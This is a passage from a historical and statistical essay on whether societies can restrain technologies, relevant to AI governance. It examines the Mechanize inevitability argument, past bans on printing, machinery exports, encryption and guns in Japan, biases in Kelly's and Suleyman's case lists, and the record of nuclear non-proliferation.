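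All three links have existed in practice. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on voluntary guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats as a forerunner of recent controls on AI chips. Its members acted as a common supplier so that an order refused in one country would not go to a firm in another, as the Italian's had gone to Belgium. But in the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company got around these limits and sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

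Rivalry also links actors' choices, but with the opposite effect. If 20 actors decide independently, one builds the machine on average. If the first builder frightens the other 19 into following, the average rises to about 13. How much harm this does also depends on the technology. Even one builder may be too many for a weapon that could kill millions, but a ban on a polluting product has mostly worked if 19 out of 20 countries obey it.

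### The Mechanize essay

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, made these pressures part of a general theory of history. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone decides. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Barnett who wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models.) They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

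Their argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention tends to follow quickly, and often more than once. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium, by running a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining.

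Societies with no contact also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and large stone buildings. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They accept that restraint works when a substitute does nearly the same job at nearly the same price. Countries could hold back nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons. They say nobody has cloned humans because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. A critic would therefore have to find a technology that people left unbuilt even though it promised quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages, since a list of successful bans does not refute their argument.

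Mechanize has an interest in the conclusion. The company works towards automating all jobs, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. Two of its founders, Besiroglu and Erdil, had been much less certain two years earlier. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* they gave about even odds to widespread automation, and the explosive growth they expected from it, by the end of the century. They also thought regulation was a more plausible obstacle than it had been a decade before, because advanced AI needed large, visible data centres. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the 2025 essay gives few new ones. Its historical evidence that restrictions fail consists of four cases, one of which is nuclear weapons.

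### Printing

The oldest case is the attempt by Catholic monarchies to control the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Barnett and colleagues say it failed to curb the growth of Protestantism. The economist Jared Rubin calculated in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Francis I of France tried the bluntest restriction in January 1535, when he banned all printing on pain of death after Protestants had put up posters attacking the Mass. He suspended the ban within weeks and proposed to allow twelve approved printers in Paris instead.

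But most rulers wanted to control printers, not abolish printing, and some succeeded. In Spain and Italy, censorship and persecution together kept Protestantism marginal. In England, the Crown gave the London Stationers' Company a near-monopoly of printing in 1557, and a decree of 1586 confined presses to London, Oxford and Cambridge. These controls broke down in the 1640s, when king and Parliament went to war, but Parliament restored them in 1662. Printers opened shops in most provincial towns only after the licensing law lapsed in 1695. England therefore limited who had a press fairly well for over a century, with one large interruption.

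Ottoman Muslims did not print a book in Turkish until 1729, more than 270 years after Gutenberg's Bible. Historians dispute whether the sultans ever banned printing, so the delay may not be an example of successful restraint. Scribes were plentiful, and demand for printed books may have been low.

### Machinery exports

Britain's ban on exporting machinery began in 1695, over a hundred years before the early nineteenth-century date given by Barnett and colleagues. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, lists a law on textile machines from that year, a wider one from 1718 and others up to 1799. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the ban on machines in 1843. Jeremy found that officials were very ingenious, but that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

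Smugglers took machines apart and moved the pieces on coastal ships, whose cargo customs officers did not inspect as exports. If officers seized some of the pieces, the owner could buy them back for a token sum, because nobody else wanted them, and ship them again. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* for February 1841 records that one man exported 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as chaff cutters, a farm tool. Another told the Board of Trade that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours whether or not he got a licence.

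According to the machine makers' figures in the same debate, smugglers charged 10 to 25 per cent of a small machine's value, 40 to 50 per cent for a bulky one, and 25 per cent on average for everything in a cotton mill. At these prices, the ban worked more like an export tax of about 25 per cent than a prohibition. The machine makers wanted repeal and had reason to exaggerate how poorly the ban worked, but a senior customs official had been saying much the same since 1824.

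The ban also encouraged foreigners to learn the trade. In Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* for May 1826, a member of Parliament described agents in Manchester who were hiring English workers to go abroad and build the machines the agents could not legally buy. Another member recalled that when Britain stopped selling France copper plates for ships' hulls, the French set up their own works, and the one at Rouen became a formidable rival.

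It is harder to say whether the laws delayed the spread of the machines. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill in Derbyshire in the early 1770s, and the first successful American one started in 1790. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) describes water-powered spinning as extremely difficult to master and says that Americans who tried to copy it from hearsay failed commercially. They succeeded after Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire mill, emigrated with the knowledge in his head. Francis Cabot Lowell later toured British factories and memorised their equipment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* (2025). Jeremy's later paper *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry* also finds that the technology spread mainly through migrant workers, and that secretiveness was the greatest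 barrier to its spread. The law may therefore have caused only a small part of the delay of nearly twenty years.

France shows that a technology can cross a border and still not spread. French spinners knew about the British machines by 1800, but few adopted them, because British yarn was half the price of what French machines could produce. Napoleon then tried to shut British goods out of Europe, and his blockade worked much better in the north than in the south. Juhász (2014) uses this difference as a natural experiment in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*. The regions that became better protected from British competition expanded mechanised spinning more than the others. The difference in growth between a well-protected region and a poorly protected one was about as large as an average region's entire spinning capacity at the end of the blockade. In 1850, France and Belgium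 still had larger spinning industries than the continental countries that had stayed open to British trade. Juhász concludes that adoption was "far from inevitable". Britain's cheap yarn may have held back French spinning more than its refusal to sell machines.

### Encryption

The last of the three cases is the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. According to the essay, the government classified encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted a chip with a built-in back door, but these efforts collapsed within five years as software spread over the internet.

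The outcome is right, but some of the details are wrong. The restrictions began well before the 1990s. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) quotes a legal scholar who wrote in 1996 that the United States had tried for two decades or more to keep strong mass-market encryption from spreading abroad. In the best-known case involving a developer, the Justice Department investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years because foreigners had obtained his encryption program PGP, but it dropped the case in January 1996 without prosecuting him (*Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, IEEE, 1996).

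The Clipper Chip, which the White House proposed in 1993, failed fastest. It would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of every key. The next year, 80 per cent of Americans in a poll opposed it, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption.

The export controls lasted longer. In the mid-1990s the government usually refused licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits, a length its own codebreakers could crack. When the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could send a book on cryptography abroad, officials allowed the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code. The government relaxed the controls in stages from 1996 and dropped nearly all of them for retail products in September 1999.

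The policy clearly failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners for good. But Kehl and colleagues, who are critical of the controls, say that officials also wanted to delay its spread so that they could keep gathering intelligence. Companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Lotus removed or weakened encryption in the products they sold abroad. Firms that could not afford to make two versions sometimes sold the weak one at home as well. The amount of intelligence the United States gained from this is secret, so outsiders cannot say whether the delay was worthwhile.

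The controls also weakened software security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick some web browsers into using the old export-grade keys, because many websites still supported them. One of the vulnerable sites belonged to the National Security Agency, which had pushed for weak keys.

### Drago's replies

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the Mechanize essay point by point. Drago also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users.

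One reply uses the essay's own example of the Aztecs, who had no carts. Drago doubts that the lack of draught animals explains this, because people can push a wheelbarrow or pull a handcart, the Maya built a paved road over sixty miles long, and the Incas had llamas. But hills and rough paths are also part of the explanation, and llamas are weak draught animals. The wheelbarrow is stronger evidence than Drago recognizes. Europeans had wheels, roads and heavy loads for thousands of years, yet wheelbarrows became common there only in the thirteenth century, about a thousand years after the Chinese were using them. So a useful invention can fail to appear long after its prerequisites exist. This counts against inevitability, but it doesn't show that a society can deliberately forgo a useful technology, because nobody decided to do without the wheelbarrow.

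Renewable energy is a better example of deliberate choice. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while they were still much too expensive to compete, manufacturers learned by making more, and the cost of solar electricity fell by more than four-fifths in the 2010s. Renewables made up nearly half of the world's generating capacity in 2025 but produced about a third of its electricity, not close to half, as Drago says. They also did not restrain the older technology, since the world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year. But the subsidies expose a gap in the Mechanize argument. If people can restrain a technology once it has a good substitute, and governments can pay to develop substitutes, then people have some control over which technologies they can restrain.

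Drago's most serious objection is that nothing could prove the essay wrong, because it can call a technology's advantage decisive if the technology arrives and too small or too slow if people leave it alone. The essay's treatment of cloning is open to this objection, but the objection is less fair for nuclear weapons, whose advantage over ordinary bombs anyone could have calculated before the first test. The remedy, as with the word "useful" in Grove's law, is to measure the advantage separately from the outcome, for example by the price smugglers could charge.

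By that measure, British machinery is a poor test of the theory. Paying a quarter more for a mill's machines was a nuisance, and it didn't give a manufacturer an overwhelming advantage. Gladstone calculated that repealing the ban would lower the cost of foreigners' finished goods by half a per cent at most. By the essay's reasoning, a technology with so small an advantage should have been fairly easy to restrain, but it still leaked. The case shows how weak one country's customs service was, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could restrain a technology that gave a decisive advantage.

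### Whether, when and in what form

Barnett and colleagues combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that somebody will eventually make a given invention. The second is that nobody can change when it arrives, what comes before it, or what form it takes.

Multiple discovery is good evidence for the first claim, at least where many people are working on the same problem and can read each other's work. Hall and Héroult knew the same chemistry and could both use the newly improved electric generator. If either had died young, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But a treaty or shared norm could discourage most of the people in a field at once, and lists of simultaneous inventions don't show what would happen then.

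The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. The Aztecs and the Spanish independently developed cities and taxes, but in 1519 the Aztecs had no iron tools, which smiths in parts of Europe and Asia had been making for some 2,500 years. The Incas governed millions of people without writing, using knotted cords for their records. The order and timing of development differed by far more than any AI policy is likely to achieve. A rule about key lengths weakened the encryption available to the public for years, and a war brought spinning mills to northern France early.

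The essay itself accepts that people may delay a technology or regulate its use, but says the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. It then asks engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable." If hiring a few more engineers can speed up full automation, then persuading engineers to stay away or limiting their chips should be able to delay it.

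## Counting the cases: what lists of failed bans can show

The Mechanize essay supports its claim that restrictions fail with four cases, and a determined writer could find four cases for almost any view of history. A longer list should be more reliable, but it can still mislead if a case had to turn out a certain way to be included. Kevin Kelly looked for every large ban on a technology in the last thousand years and concluded that bans only postpone technologies. Mustafa Suleyman drew a similar conclusion from a list of the technologies that changed the world most.

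### Kelly's forty prohibitions

Kelly published the survey as *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006) on his blog, The Technium. He counted a prohibition as large-scale if a culture, a religious group or a nation officially forbade a specific technology, and left out bans by individuals and small localities. He found about 40, including bans on crossbows, bathtubs, vaccines, blood transfusions and television.

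A few of these bans lasted a century or more. By Kelly's figures, Japan outlawed guns for 100 years, Italy restricted silk reeling for 200, and Ming China outlawed ships of exploration for 300. Kelly plotted each ban's length against the year it began and found that bans have become shorter. He thinks this is because technologies now go out of date faster, so the bans on them do too. He writes that prohibitions "are in effect postponements". He adds that it is much harder to say whether bans work while they last, and that some people, such as the Amish, find a delay useful enough.

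Kelly thinks 40 bans in a thousand years is remarkably few, and infers that societies accept new technology by default. That is probably right, but it is weak evidence on whether bans fail. If governments tried to stop only 40 technologies out of many thousands, nearly all the others spread because nobody tried to stop them.

A ban that ends hasn't necessarily failed, either. French authorities stopped blood transfusion around 1670, after a patient died. Doctors took it up again in the nineteenth century, and it became reasonably safe only after Karl Landsteiner discovered blood groups in 1900. Under Kelly's method, the ban would count as a postponement, but the postponement saved lives. Kelly also sees it as a sign of weakness that bans don't last much longer than the normal life of a technology. But a ban that lasts until people would have lost interest anyway has prevented nearly all the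 use it was meant to prevent.

### The bans missing from the chart

Kelly says his chart "includes only prohibitions that have concluded". He seems to have drawn it in February 2006, so a ban that began in 1986 could appear on it only if it had lasted less than 20 years. The international ban on biological weapons, in force since 1975, could not appear. Leaving out bans that have not ended causes an error called censoring, which makes recent bans look short here.

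An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that four bans began in each of five years, and that in every group one ban lasts 10 years, one 40, one 80 and one 160. The average is always 72.5 years, so bans are not getting shorter. Someone who draws Kelly's chart in 2006 would nevertheless see this:

| Year the bans began | Longest ban the chart could show | Bans that had ended by 2006 | Average on the chart |
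|---|---|---|---|
| 1706 | 300 years | 10, 40, 80 and 160 years | 72.5 years |
| 1806 | 200 years | 10, 40, 80 and 160 years | 72.5 years |
| 1906 | 100 years | 10, 40 and 80 years | 43.3 years |
| 1956 | 50 years | 10 and 40 years | 25 years |
| 1986 | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years |

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They solve it with a survival estimate, which counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed. The first step in applying this method to bans is to calculate, for each duration at which a ban ended, what share of the bans known to have lasted that long went on to last longer. The shares are then multiplied together.

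In the example, all 20 bans reached 10 years, and 15 of them continued. The three unfinished bans from 1986 leave the calculation at 20 years, because nobody in 2006 could know what would happen to them next. That leaves 12 bans that reached 40 years, of which 8 continued. Two unfinished bans from 1956 leave at 50 years, so 6 reached 80 years, and 3 of those continued. The estimated share of bans that last more than 80 years is therefore

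15/20 × 8/12 × 3/6 = 1/4,

which is the true figure. The method also gives the right answer for old and recent bans separately:

| Share of bans lasting more than | 10 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Finished bans only | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Survival estimate, bans begun before 1900 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Survival estimate, bans begun after 1900 | 75% | 50% | 25% |

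Real bans would be less tidy, and no method can show from a ban's first 20 years whether it will last 80. The estimate also works only if somebody has listed the bans still in force as carefully as those that have ended.

Kelly may still be right that bans have become shorter. Censoring barely affects the older part of the chart, since a ban from 1700 had 306 years to end. If eighteenth-century bans were much shorter than fifteenth-century ones, something else must explain it. The cause could be faster technical change, as Kelly thinks, or gaps in the records. A six-month ban in 1350 has probably left less trace than a six-month ban in 1950, so the medieval bans we know about are likely to be the long ones. Historians do remember the ban on printing that Francis I suspended within weeks, but probably because he was a king and had threatened to hang printers.

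### Suleyman's twenty-four technologies

Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, is about AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. In the opening chapter, available as Porchlight's *The Coming Wave* (2024), Suleyman describes a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every foundational technology, from pickaxes to phones, has become cheaper and easier to use and has eventually spread widely. He concludes that containing the new technologies appears impossible today.

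One reason is that inventors soon lose control of their inventions. In another extract, in *From the Page*, Suleyman (2025) gives the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers did not intend their coolants to damage the ozone layer. But governments later phased out most of those coolants, so society can still control some technologies after their inventors cannot.

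In "AI's Wave", their review of *The Coming Wave* for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs note that the book's first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible" and its second-last "Containment Must Be Possible". The two titles are compatible if Suleyman means that containment is impossible with present institutions and that people must therefore build new ones. Bhaskar and Suleyman propose a programme with ten layers, including technical safety, audits, licensing, treaties, popular movements and the use of choke points in a technology's supply to buy time. So although Suleyman talks of an immutable law, he thinks people can slow some technologies and that doing so would be worthwhile.

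Suleyman blames the lack of preparation partly on "pessimism aversion", a tendency to look away from frightening possibilities or dismiss them as scaremongering. This is the psychological half of the argument that people cannot control what they build. Some such tendency surely exists, but the label is too easy to apply, since it can be used against anyone who finds Suleyman's forecast too gloomy. Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether Suleyman himself is avoiding pessimism when he hopes for global rules that no existing body could enforce.

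The historical half relies heavily on a count of general-purpose technologies, which are those used throughout the economy, such as electricity. According to Air University's *The Coming Wave*, a review by an American Air Force captain, Suleyman lists 24 that have already spread across the globe and says a 25th is on its way. The count comes from the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, whose list begins with the domestication of plants and includes writing, the three-masted sailing ship and the internet.

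All 24 general purpose technologies on the list spread, because a technology joins the list only after it has spread. In *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017) name six features that identify such a technology, including a wide range of applications. They explain that hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential but don't qualify because they never became efficient enough to be used everywhere. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 but clearly did by 1990.

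This is selection bias, because the list includes only technologies that spread. The rate at which technologies spread is the number that spread divided by the number that could have. The list gives the first number, 24, but not the second. If there were 30 comparable technologies, the rate would be 80 per cent, and if there were 240, it would be 10 per cent. Choosing cases this way suited Lipsey and his colleagues, who wanted to know how important technologies affect economic growth, not how often technologies become important.

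A fairer list would have been hard to draw up in advance, because a general-purpose technology often looks narrow and specialised at first, as Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) point out in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*. But people have occasionally recorded their expectations before they knew the outcome. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright had a panel check the list in 2002, the panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. Computing and communications, the field on the list closest to AI, had by far the best record, at about 80 per cent. Most of the failures probably had nothing to do with restraint, but they show how different the record looks when failed predictions are included.

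Historians have other complaints. Mitcham and Fuchs expect professional historians of technology to find the wave metaphor simplistic. David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2006) argues more broadly that histories of technology dwell on a few famous inventions and neglect the many that failed and the old techniques that people went on using. The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the label "general-purpose" identifies the important technologies, since the cotton gin had enormous effects with only one purpose and the felt-tip pen hardly matters despite its many uses. Bekar and colleagues reply that their definition excludes the pen because it has close substitutes.

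One of Suleyman's examples of failed containment is the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press. This is an odd example of failure if the sultans did ban printing, since the delay lasted more than two centuries, and if they didn't, the case shouldn't be on a list of bans at all.

### Technologies that nobody built

Lists can also miss cases of successful restraint, as the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People remember a new weapon that appeared despite a treaty, but few remember one that was proposed but never built. In other cases no record survives, or the technology is so absent from modern life that nobody thinks to ask why. Maas therefore considers his own long list, which includes atomic aircraft, a Soviet internet and many unbuilt weapons, an undercount.

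He also thinks people explain away the known cases. When a state gives up a promising technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the technology never worked and that the state would have raced to develop it if it had. This worry is reasonable and resembles Drago's complaint about the Mechanize essay.

Statisticians have a rough way of estimating how many cases a search has missed, much like the way biologists count fish in a lake. Suppose one historian finds 40 cases of restraint, another finds 30 without seeing the first list, and 12 cases appear on both. The second historian has found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 per cent. If that is also the share of all cases that the second historian found, there are 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 cases, of which the two have missed 42. The true number is probably higher, because both historians will find the famous cases, and the method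 cannot detect decisions that nobody wrote down.

One objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they were useless or too expensive. Maas concedes this for some of his cases, and says that others ended because of political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. He sees genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion in only a few. His examples of long delays are even more mixed. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733, and the wheelbarrow came late to Europe, but both delays were oversights. The table shows how a fair count might treat four of his cases.

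| Technology | What happened | Treatment in a fair count |
|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle | Nobody thought of it for millennia | Leave out, because nobody made a decision |
| Mechanised sawmills in England | Investors wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them | Count as evidence that fear of the law deters investment, not as a deliberate ban |
| OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network | Officials refused to go ahead, partly because ministries were fighting over it | Count as a technology left unbuilt by choice, but not for the sake of safety |
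| Project West Ford, a belt of copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals | The United States launched the needles in 1963, but satellites soon did the job better | Leave out, because the technology worked and then became redundant |

"Too expensive" needs particular care as an explanation, because a technology's high cost may come from physics or from precautions required by law. If the law is the reason, the cost is a result of control. The best evidence is what people wrote before the decision. If engineers had reported that a machine would work and a ministry had offered to pay for it, an official's later remark that it was never practical should carry little weight.

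An invented example shows how much the success rate of restraint depends on which cases are counted. Suppose researchers find 60 technologies that nobody built and 30 that spread in spite of restrictions. Of the 60, 35 did not work or attracted no buyers, 10 would have worked but were dropped because people feared the harm, and 15 were dropped for a mixture of fear and cost. Someone who counts all 60 as restraint gets a success rate of 60 in 90, or 67 per cent. Someone who looks only at the technologies that exist today gets zero. A fair count leaves out the 35 that nobody wanted or could build. If the mixed cases are also left out, restraint succeeded in 10 of 40 cases, or 25 per cent. If they all count as restraint, it succeeded in 25 of 55, or 45 per cent. It would be more accurate to report the whole range, with a separate figure for each kind of control.

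A count of how often inventions spread, rather than how often restraint succeeds, must still include the 35 useless technologies, because they are inventions that failed to spread.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Even a carefully designed count depends on getting each case right, and one of the most popular cases is badly wrong. Kelly writes that Japan outlawed guns for a century. Maas lists a 250-year ban under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1867. In Allan Dafoe's version, described earlier, Japan went without firearms for roughly two hundred years.

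The story became famous through *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a short book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) summarises it. Portuguese sailors brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making excellent copies. By 1575 one army could field 10,000 men with guns. But the samurai, who had spent their lives mastering the sword, resented peasants who could kill them after a little training. From 1603, on Perrin's account, the rulers made gunmaking a government monopoly and allowed very little production. Guns fell out of use until American warships arrived in 1853.

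Perrin concluded that people can control technology, and hoped this would apply to nuclear weapons. Watt, a historian, did not doubt the episode itself, but he doubted that such an odd case, in a closed feudal society during a long peace, could establish anything that general.

*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects findings by historians of Japan which show that villagers owned guns throughout the Tokugawa period. In 1641, villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 2,173 guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 and warriors only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 the mountain had 586. In the "sword hunt" of 1588, the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi had ordered peasants to hand in their weapons. The order mentioned firearms, but officials mainly wanted swords, which marked a man as a warrior. After a great rebellion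 in 1637–38, a lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back the next year.

Villagers needed guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for much of the Tokugawa period people thought of guns as farm tools. The samurai did not despise guns. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes schools of marksmanship that treated shooting as a martial art, and a ceremonial salvo that the shoguns fired at New Year. He cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation. Gunsmiths in Sakai, a centre of the trade, made 3,883 guns in 1653, half a century after the Japanese supposedly began giving them up.

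Perrin still has defenders. An essay published by the Nippon Foundation argues that specialists dismissed him over minor errors. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, admits to not being an expert but thinks historians have moved too quickly from "Perrin misdiagnosed the causes" to "Japan didn't abandon firearms". The counts of guns in villages answer this objection on ownership, because they are evidence of how many guns there were, regardless of anyone's motives.

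The defenders have a better case on warfare. Gunmaking in Sakai had fallen steeply by about 1700. The Japanese knew of flintlocks, a more advanced design, from 1643 but never adopted them widely. In the 1850s the domains had to buy modern weapons from foreigners in a hurry. Rulers also restricted how people used the guns they had. In an ordinance of 1610, they forbade peasants to use firearms in disputes over land or water and threatened to wipe out any village that disobeyed. Villages kept track of who could use each gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish. Lords and peasants came to an unspoken agreement not to shoot at each other, so protesters who brought guns to an uprising fired them only as signals.

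Japan therefore still built guns and only partly limited who had them, but for about two centuries it had considerable success in limiting their use against people. It is uncertain how much of that success was due to the rules, because Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1850s, and armies at peace have little need for better guns. The shoguns' control of weapons helped to keep the peace, which in turn made weapons easier to control, so we cannot separate the two effects using one country's history.

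Kelly's chart should drop Japan's century-long ban on guns and might add a much longer restriction on their use. His three-century ban on Chinese exploration ships also needs checking, since the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, only 211 years after the last of its great expeditions returned. Kelly says only a handful of bans lasted several hundred years, so correcting two of them could noticeably change the slope of the chart, even before anyone adds the bans that were still in force.

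## Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Kelly's chart left out bans still in force, including the most ambitious, which cover weapons that can kill thousands or millions of people. The table applies the four meanings of control to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main means of control | Treaties, inspections, limits on fuel, alliances, threats | A treaty without inspections | A treaty with inspections |
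| Leaving them unbuilt | Failed in 1945, though most countries have never built one | The United States stopped in 1969, but the Soviet Union carried on in secret | Failed, but governments later destroyed what they had declared |
| Limiting who has them | Nine states, far fewer than most people forecast | Unknown, since nobody inspects | Nearly all states have renounced them, and a few have cheated |
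| Limiting their use | No use in war since 1945 | Little known use since 1945 | Several campaigns, the worst by Iraq and Syria |
| Operating them safely | Crashes and false alarms, but no accidental nuclear explosion | A leak in 1979 killed at least 66 people | Some fatal accidents, but largely safe destruction |

### Early forecasts of the bomb's spread

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. Many experts shared this technological determinism about the bomb. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) collects their forecasts from declassified American documents and published studies. John F. Kennedy made the best-known ones. As a presidential candidate in 1960, he spoke of 10, 15 or 20 nuclear nations by the end of 1964, but by then there were five. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear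 Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reprints the remark.

| Forecast | What it said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beaton and Maddox, 1962 | Ten more countries could build a bomb by 1971 | Three of the ten ever did: China, India and Israel |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, February 1963 | Eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade | Two of the eight did in time (China and Israel), and India and South Africa later |
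| Kennedy, March 1963 | There might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 | Six, or seven counting India's test explosion of 1974 |
| Beaton, 1966 | 24 named countries would join by 1995 | Two of the 24 did: Pakistan and South Africa |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries had both the potential and an incentive | Two of the ten did: Pakistan and South Africa |

Beaton and Maddox were optimistic for their time. They thought Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had chosen not to, so Healey's rule may already have been false when he wrote it. After China's nuclear test in 1964, Beaton changed his mind and made the most pessimistic forecast in the table.

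The gap between forecast and outcome does not measure how well control worked. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that more nuclear powers would appear "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. He was warning of a danger he hoped to prevent. Yusuf finds that other forecasters looked at which countries had the industry to make a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted one. Some of the apparent success of control therefore reflects forecasts that were too high.

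Analysts also sometimes underestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. In August 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one five days after the agency circulated its report. But overestimates were much more common. By 1975 the CIA was so pessimistic that it thought the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* that American experts shared a view of nuclear history that limited the policies they could imagine.

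### Programmes that governments gave up

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one (16 according to another summary of the paper) and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The other 21 stopped short of a bomb, and South Africa later dismantled the ones it had. Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, puts the number of programmes undertaken or considered at roughly 31 to 38. On the higher count, 29 did not leave the country a nuclear power.

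The success rate of control again depends on which countries are counted. About a third of the countries that considered building a nuclear bomb built one, compared with about 60 per cent of those that launched a programme. The second figure leaves out every government that diplomacy or public opinion stopped before it launched a programme, though people who think determined states always succeed will prefer it.

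Countries ended their nuclear weapons programs for different reasons. Sweden gave up in the 1960s because of cost, public opposition and the expectation of American help in a war. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, which was hard to resist while they depended on American protection. Argentina and Brazil wound down their rivalry as civilians replaced military rulers, and they have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1991. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the Cold War ended in southern Africa and the white government prepared to give up power.

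Others stopped because of force or the threat of it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and after the 1991 Gulf War UN inspectors dismantled what remained of Iraq's programme. Libya surrendered its equipment in 2003 after negotiations with Britain and the United States. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants.

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan are harder to classify. They returned the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia in the 1990s, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) counts them with South Africa as countries that gave up actual weapons. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) does not count them as having possessed the bomb, because they never had operational control of it. Ukraine received only a soft promise of security in return for the weapons, according to HCSS's *The Four (not so noble)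 Truths about Nuclear Governance* (2025). Russia, which had joined in the promise, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A government deciding today whether to give up a weapon has reason to want a firmer guarantee.

Scholars disagree about what deserves the credit. *Never Say Never Again* (Levite) gives most of it to the political climate the United States created. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) uses data on weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012 to argue that lasting peacetime commitments work better than coercion, which sometimes makes a government want a bomb more. This comparison is hard to make fairly because governments tend to threaten the countries that most want a bomb, so threats would have a worse record even if they worked equally well on any given country. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* summarises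 her advice as making weapons harder to acquire and easier to give up.

### How safeguards and fuel controls work

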